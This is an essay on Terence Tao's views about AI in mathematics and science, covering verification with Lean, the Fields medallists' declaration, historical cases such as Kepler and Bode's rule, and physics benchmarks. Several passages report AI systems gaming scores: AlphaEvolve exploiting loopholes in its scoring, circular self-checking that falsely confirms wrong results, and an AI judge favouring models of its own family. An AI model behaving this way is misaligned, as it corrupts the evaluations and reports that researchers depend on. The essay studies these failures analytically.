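Klowden and Tao accept part of Tymoczko's description but don't treat it as an objection. They recall that the computer proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, were controversial at first. Mathematicians came to trust such proofs after authors began publishing code that others could rerun, separating the computations from the conceptual argument, and adding sanity checks. They think this moved the standard of proof closer to that of the natural sciences.

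The reply is a good defence of believing the theorem, but it is weaker on understanding. At least one person understood each part of the classification when writing it, whereas an AI-written proof of millions of lines may contain parts that no one has ever understood.

### Problem-solving as a proxy

Tao lectured on the purpose of mathematics at the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer of 2026. In the essay based on that lecture, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) assumed that AI would become capable of research-level mathematics and asked what the goals of that research are.

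The assumption looked less hypothetical after 8 September, when OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Four days later, in *After Math*, a guest post on Tao's blog, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) asked whether mathematics was about to be "solved" in the way many people say chess and Go have been.

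On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, published a declaration, which he posted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, and they object to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks, not to the correctness of the proofs. Solving a problem, they write, is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". Companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time for a proper write-up or for citing the work they build on. The signatories also fear for students, who have traditionally developed their skills on suitable open problems.

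The declaration is a forecast by people with a stake in the profession, and it contains no measurements of the harm they predict. But if they are right, better verification would not help, and it could even speed up the harm by making AI proofs easier to trust.

Tao developed the argument in *Math 2.0* (2026), a public lecture at Caltech on 9 October. His slides describe a past era of "proof scarcity", when a solution to an open problem was rare and took expertise, so it was a fairly accurate sign that somebody had understood something new. In the present era of "proof abundance", a user with no special expertise can increasingly often get a solution by prompting a model. Tao concludes that solving problems has become a misleading measure of progress, and that pursuing it blindly is now "actively harmful".

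Tao also explains that AI companies concentrated on mathematics because proofs are objectively verifiable and entirely digital, and because there are many high-quality examples to train on. Verifiability also makes Lean possible, so the property that lets mathematicians trust an unreliable AI helped make their subject an early target.

Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes one remedy in *If math is more than proof*, another guest post on Tao's blog. He would reward a new and compelling "motivated explanation" as highly as mathematicians have rewarded proofs of open problems. Tao's own plan, which he calls "Math 2.0", is to use AI to support the mathematical community and the understanding it produces. He was still presenting it at Harvard in November, where he called the future "quite bright", according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*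 (2026).

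## What does Tao say about AI in fields that have no formal check?

Most fields, including history and medicine, have no program like Lean that can decide whether an argument is valid. Tao gave his most general view of AI in such fields on 4 March 2026, in a conversation with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. He said that the amount of automation people can profitably use before it turns into slop is "roughly proportionate to how stringent your verification is". The transcript, OpenAI's *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (2026), often misidentifies speakers, but The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math* also credits this sentence to him.

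In another answer, Tao said that a workflow can use only so much AI before the AI causes more problems than it solves. He thought the ability to verify was one of the main things that set this limit. The transcript attributes this answer to the moderator, but it is evidently Tao's.

### What a mistake costs

Tao gave no formula for his rule, but the earlier example of 1,000 AI-written proofs, 20 of them correct, shows how it could work. Suppose accepting a wrong result does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. The AI is then worth using only if the check lets through fewer than 20 of the 980 wrong results. If a wrong result does ten times as much harm, the check can let through at most one.

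In the same conversation, Tao said that mathematics is a relatively safe place to experiment with AI because a failed proof strategy does very little harm, whereas a collapsed bridge or a surgical error can do a great deal. Bridge building and surgery need stricter checks than mathematics to support the same amount of automation, but their checks are usually weaker.

Parts of mathematics lack a strict check too. Tao said that an AI might propose a hundred strategies for a problem, but only a human expert can give an informed opinion on them. The same is true of a new definition, or a theory meant to explain many results at once. He had seen this difficulty in First Proof, the public challenge of ten problems in February 2026. Some of the AI-generated proofs were terrible and some were quite good, but the mathematicians had no effective way to judge how novel or interesting each one was.

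### Why mathematics suits AI

Tao argued in "Math 2.0" that AI companies turned to mathematics early because proofs are digital and verifiable, and because good training data is plentiful. Mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof, even when they disagree about which problems are interesting.

Tao finds AI much weaker at tasks that are subjective, depend on interaction with the real world, or have little data. At Harvard in November he called mathematics "almost the easiest task for AI to do", according to FAS Current, but added that AI still cannot write a good textbook. There is no objective test of whether a textbook is good, even though textbooks are as digital as proofs and AI developers have many to train on.

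Other fields can sometimes obtain the data they lack, though it can take great effort. At the March event, an audience member said the public tends to think that AI alone solved the problem of predicting the shapes of proteins, but that Google DeepMind's system, AlphaFold, relied on the Protein Data Bank, which people built over decades. Tao agreed that this was an important point. His much older example of the same dependence is the astronomer Johannes Kepler.

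### Kepler needed Brahe

In his interview with Patel, Tao used Kepler's story to show why easily generated ideas are not enough without a way to check them. Patel had suggested that Kepler resembled an LLM running at a high "temperature", which makes its output more random. Kepler spent years trying out relationships between the planets, some involving musical harmonies.

In one of his early theories, Kepler proposed that a Platonic solid fitted into each gap between the planets' orbits. Astronomers knew of six planets, which left five gaps, and there are exactly five Platonic solids, the cube and four other regular solids. To test the theory, Kepler needed the observations of Tycho Brahe, who had spent decades recording the positions of the planets about ten times more precisely than anyone before him. The theory was beautiful, but it was off by roughly 10%. Kepler kept working with the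 data and eventually found that the orbits are ellipses.

Tao concluded that people should celebrate Brahe for his observations as well as Kepler for his theories. A modern AI system can produce a thousand theories for a scientific problem, but it cannot produce decades of observations through more reasoning. Scientists can usually reach a consensus on a single paper within a few years, he said, but that process cannot handle a thousand new papers a day.

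### When the evidence misleads

Even good data can support a false theory. Under Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Kepler had only six data points for it, and Tao thinks he was lucky that they led him to the right answer.

Johann Bode, a later astronomer, fitted a different pattern to the same distances. It uses the numbers 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 and so on, each double the last, with 0.4 added to each. The results are close to the planets' distances from the Sun, starting with Venus and taking the Earth's distance as 1, but astronomers knew of no planet at 2.8.

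| Body | Discovered | Bode's rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | Antiquity | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Ceres | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Jupiter | Antiquity | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Saturn | Antiquity | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Uranus | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

Uranus fitted the rule, and then Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt, was found in the gap. Astronomers were excited because the rule had now passed two tests on bodies that were unknown when it was fitted. Neptune then turned out to be far from where the rule predicted, and Tao describes the earlier success as a numerical fluke. Kepler's law does work for Neptune, correctly giving a period of about 165 years.

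A true theory can also make poor predictions at first. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the solar system, but he assumed circular orbits, and his predictions were less accurate than those of Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, which astronomers had been refining for more than a thousand years. The Sun-centred theory became more accurate only when Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses. An AI system trained to prefer whichever theory predicted best would have rejected Copernicus's theory.

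Patel added the case of Aristarchus, who proposed a Sun-centred system in the third century BC. Critics objected that the stars should then appear to shift as the Earth moved. They do, but they are so far away that nobody could see the shift at the time.

In ordinary use, Lean doesn't accept a false theorem because the first few cases work, or reject a complete, correct proof because the idea is new. Scientific tests can lead to both kinds of mistake, so more testing doesn't always help as quickly as one would hope.

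Tao also doubts that anyone can score a scientific idea in isolation, because its value depends partly on what later scientists do with it. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, was a niche subject for a long time. Persuasion matters too. Charles Darwin could not explain how animals inherit their traits, but he wrote in plain English and made a compelling case from scattered facts. Tao said he did not know how to measure this kind of persuasion precisely enough to train an AI on it, and that it might remain "the human side of science".

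### Scores that an AI can exploit

Engineers and scientists often test ideas in computer simulations, an automatic check that is weaker than Lean but much faster than waiting for history to judge. At the March event, Tao considered an AI system trained to match a supercomputer's weather simulation. At some point, he said, the AI might exploit a quirk of the simulation that has nothing to do with real weather. He had the same worry about backdoors in proof assistants.

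He had seen it happen in his own research. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Tao and three co-authors tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In this Google DeepMind system, an LLM writes programs, a scoring program rates their results, and the LLM then modifies the best ones. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the problems and improved on several, but it sometimes raised its score by exploiting a loophole in the scoring. For example, one condition had to hold everywhere, but the scoring program tested it only at selected points.

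For example, suppose a problem asks for a formula that is never negative, and the scoring program tries only whole numbers. The formula x² − x passes every test, however many are run, but at x = ½ it gives −¼. Lean would not accept a proof that the formula is never negative, because the proof would have to cover ½ as well.

Computer programs are an important case outside mathematics where a proof can replace the tests. Programmers can state what a program must do and prove in Lean that it does so for every possible input. But the proof covers only what they state. If they require a sorting program to return a list in increasing order but forget to require that it keep all the original items, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the requirement. Many things people want from software, such as being pleasant to use, are hard to state as requirements that can be proved.

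### Using AI as a critic

In July 2025 Tao suggested a way to use unreliable AI where no strict check exists. He borrowed a distinction from computer security, where a "blue team" builds and defends a system and a "red team" looks for its weaknesses. A blue team's work is only as strong as its weakest part, just as a strong lock on the door achieves little if a window is open, so an unreliable member can do a lot of damage. The same member may be useful on the red team, where finding even one real weakness helps.

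Most proposals for AI tools had them doing blue-team work, such as writing code. Tao thought it might be better to have them criticize the work of human experts without directly replacing it.

Suppose an AI raises 20 objections to an engineer's design, and only three are right. The engineer wastes some time on the other 17 but can fix three faults. If the same AI had designed 20 parts and got only three right, the structure would be useless. Using AI as a critic has less of an advantage when objections take a lot of work to investigate. A wrong software test, for example, can leave programmers unsure whether the test or the program is at fault. Tao's suggestion also relies on someone who can tell a good objection from a bad one.

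### A language for plausible arguments

Tao's other, much more speculative idea is a "semi-formal" language he would like to have for judging whether a conjecture is plausible or a strategy promising, much as Lean checks proofs. He told Patel that this was "more of a wish than a plan".

Tao's example was the prime numbers. Carl Friedrich Gauss computed long lists of them and guessed that the number of primes up to x is roughly x divided by its natural logarithm. For x = 1,000,000 that gives about 72,000, and the true number is 78,498. Gauss could not prove that the approximation keeps improving as x grows, but later mathematicians did. Mathematicians have since found it useful to treat the primes as if they were picked at random with the right density. This model predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Tao said mathematicians were absolutely convinced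 of this even though they could not prove it.

The same model was one reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved eight months after the interview. The informal evidence had supported the correct conclusion, but nobody has a reliable way to judge how much confidence such evidence deserves.

Probability theory offers a partial method, but Tao objects that its answer depends on subjective starting assumptions. Suppose a conjecture passes three independent tests, each of which a false conjecture would pass half the time. Reasoning correctly from this evidence, someone who initially gave the conjecture a 50% chance of being true would now give it 89%, while someone who started at 1% would now give it only about 7%.

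Any such language would also have to be hard to exploit, or an AI would learn to make bad ideas look plausible. Researchers have little to calibrate it on, since there is only one history of science, with perhaps a hundred well-known turning points. Tao suggested studying small AI systems that develop their own strategies for very simple problems, such as basic arithmetic, to see which strategies lead to progress.

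### Two tests in physics

Theoretical physics is a good place to test Tao's rule because it uses a lot of mathematics, but physicists rarely check their work in a proof assistant. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. Without internet access, it got 46 right.

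Many of the problems were variations on published work. One was the four-dimensional version of a calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime. Astra solved it, but two weaker models found the original paper and used its formulas without adapting them, an error that an expert would notice.

This result shows that Tao's rule leaves out how accurate the AI is to begin with. If a system is right 98% of the time, it is useful even with a weak check, because there are few errors to catch. In the earlier example, only 2% of the proofs were correct, so the system's usefulness depended almost entirely on the checker. Astra had no formal checker, although it could run its own calculations and search the literature.

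But Chandra and colleagues could measure Astra's reliability only because they had chosen problems with known answers, which a program could compare with Astra's. A physicist with a new problem has no known answer to compare with, and cannot tell from the score whether Astra's answer is wrong. Chandra and colleagues also ran the test only once, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate of around 90%.

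The test also gave some support to Tao's idea of using AI as a critic, although that was not its purpose. The physicists at first marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong, but when they rechecked, they found that Astra was right and the experts' own solutions had subtle errors.

Astra did far worse at whole research projects. For *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks. The AI had to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper, given the sort of brief a senior scientist might write at the start of a project. Each model tried every task three times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 27% of its 168 attempts, while Astra passed 23%. The numerical results alone were correct in only 46% of Opus's attempts and 39% of Astra's, so the low scores don't come only from poor writing.

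To find out what had gone wrong, the physicists read Astra's attempts. Astra seldom lacked knowledge of physics. The most common fault, in 48% of the failures, was a lack of rigour, and one typical form was circular checking. For example, an AI might assume the wrong law of friction, use that law to simulate data, and then report that the data confirm the law. The check cannot find the mistake because it relies on the same wrong law, just as a second proof checker cannot catch a fault in the first if its author copied the faulty part.

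Grading the projects was difficult too. A program checked the numbers, but another AI system judged the papers against criteria that the physicists had written. You and colleagues found that the grading had unfairly failed nine of Astra's 168 attempts. When they tried Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, it was more lenient towards models from its own family. Lean applies the same rules whichever model wrote the proof, and it doesn't need an expert to write new criteria for every theorem.

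The two studies used different tasks and standards, so the gap between 98% and 23% has no single explanation. Still, it fits Tao's description of AI as strong on objectively verifiable problems and weak on subjective ones. Chandra and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why AI had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on its own. Before a physicist has a definite calculation to do, somebody must choose a theory, find a good question about it and turn that question into mathematics. In their experience, AI systems asked to suggest new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and when a problem proves too hard, the systems are poor at switching to an easier one that is just as interesting. Chandra and colleagues did not measure this, and could not have done so with a test made of problems with known answers.
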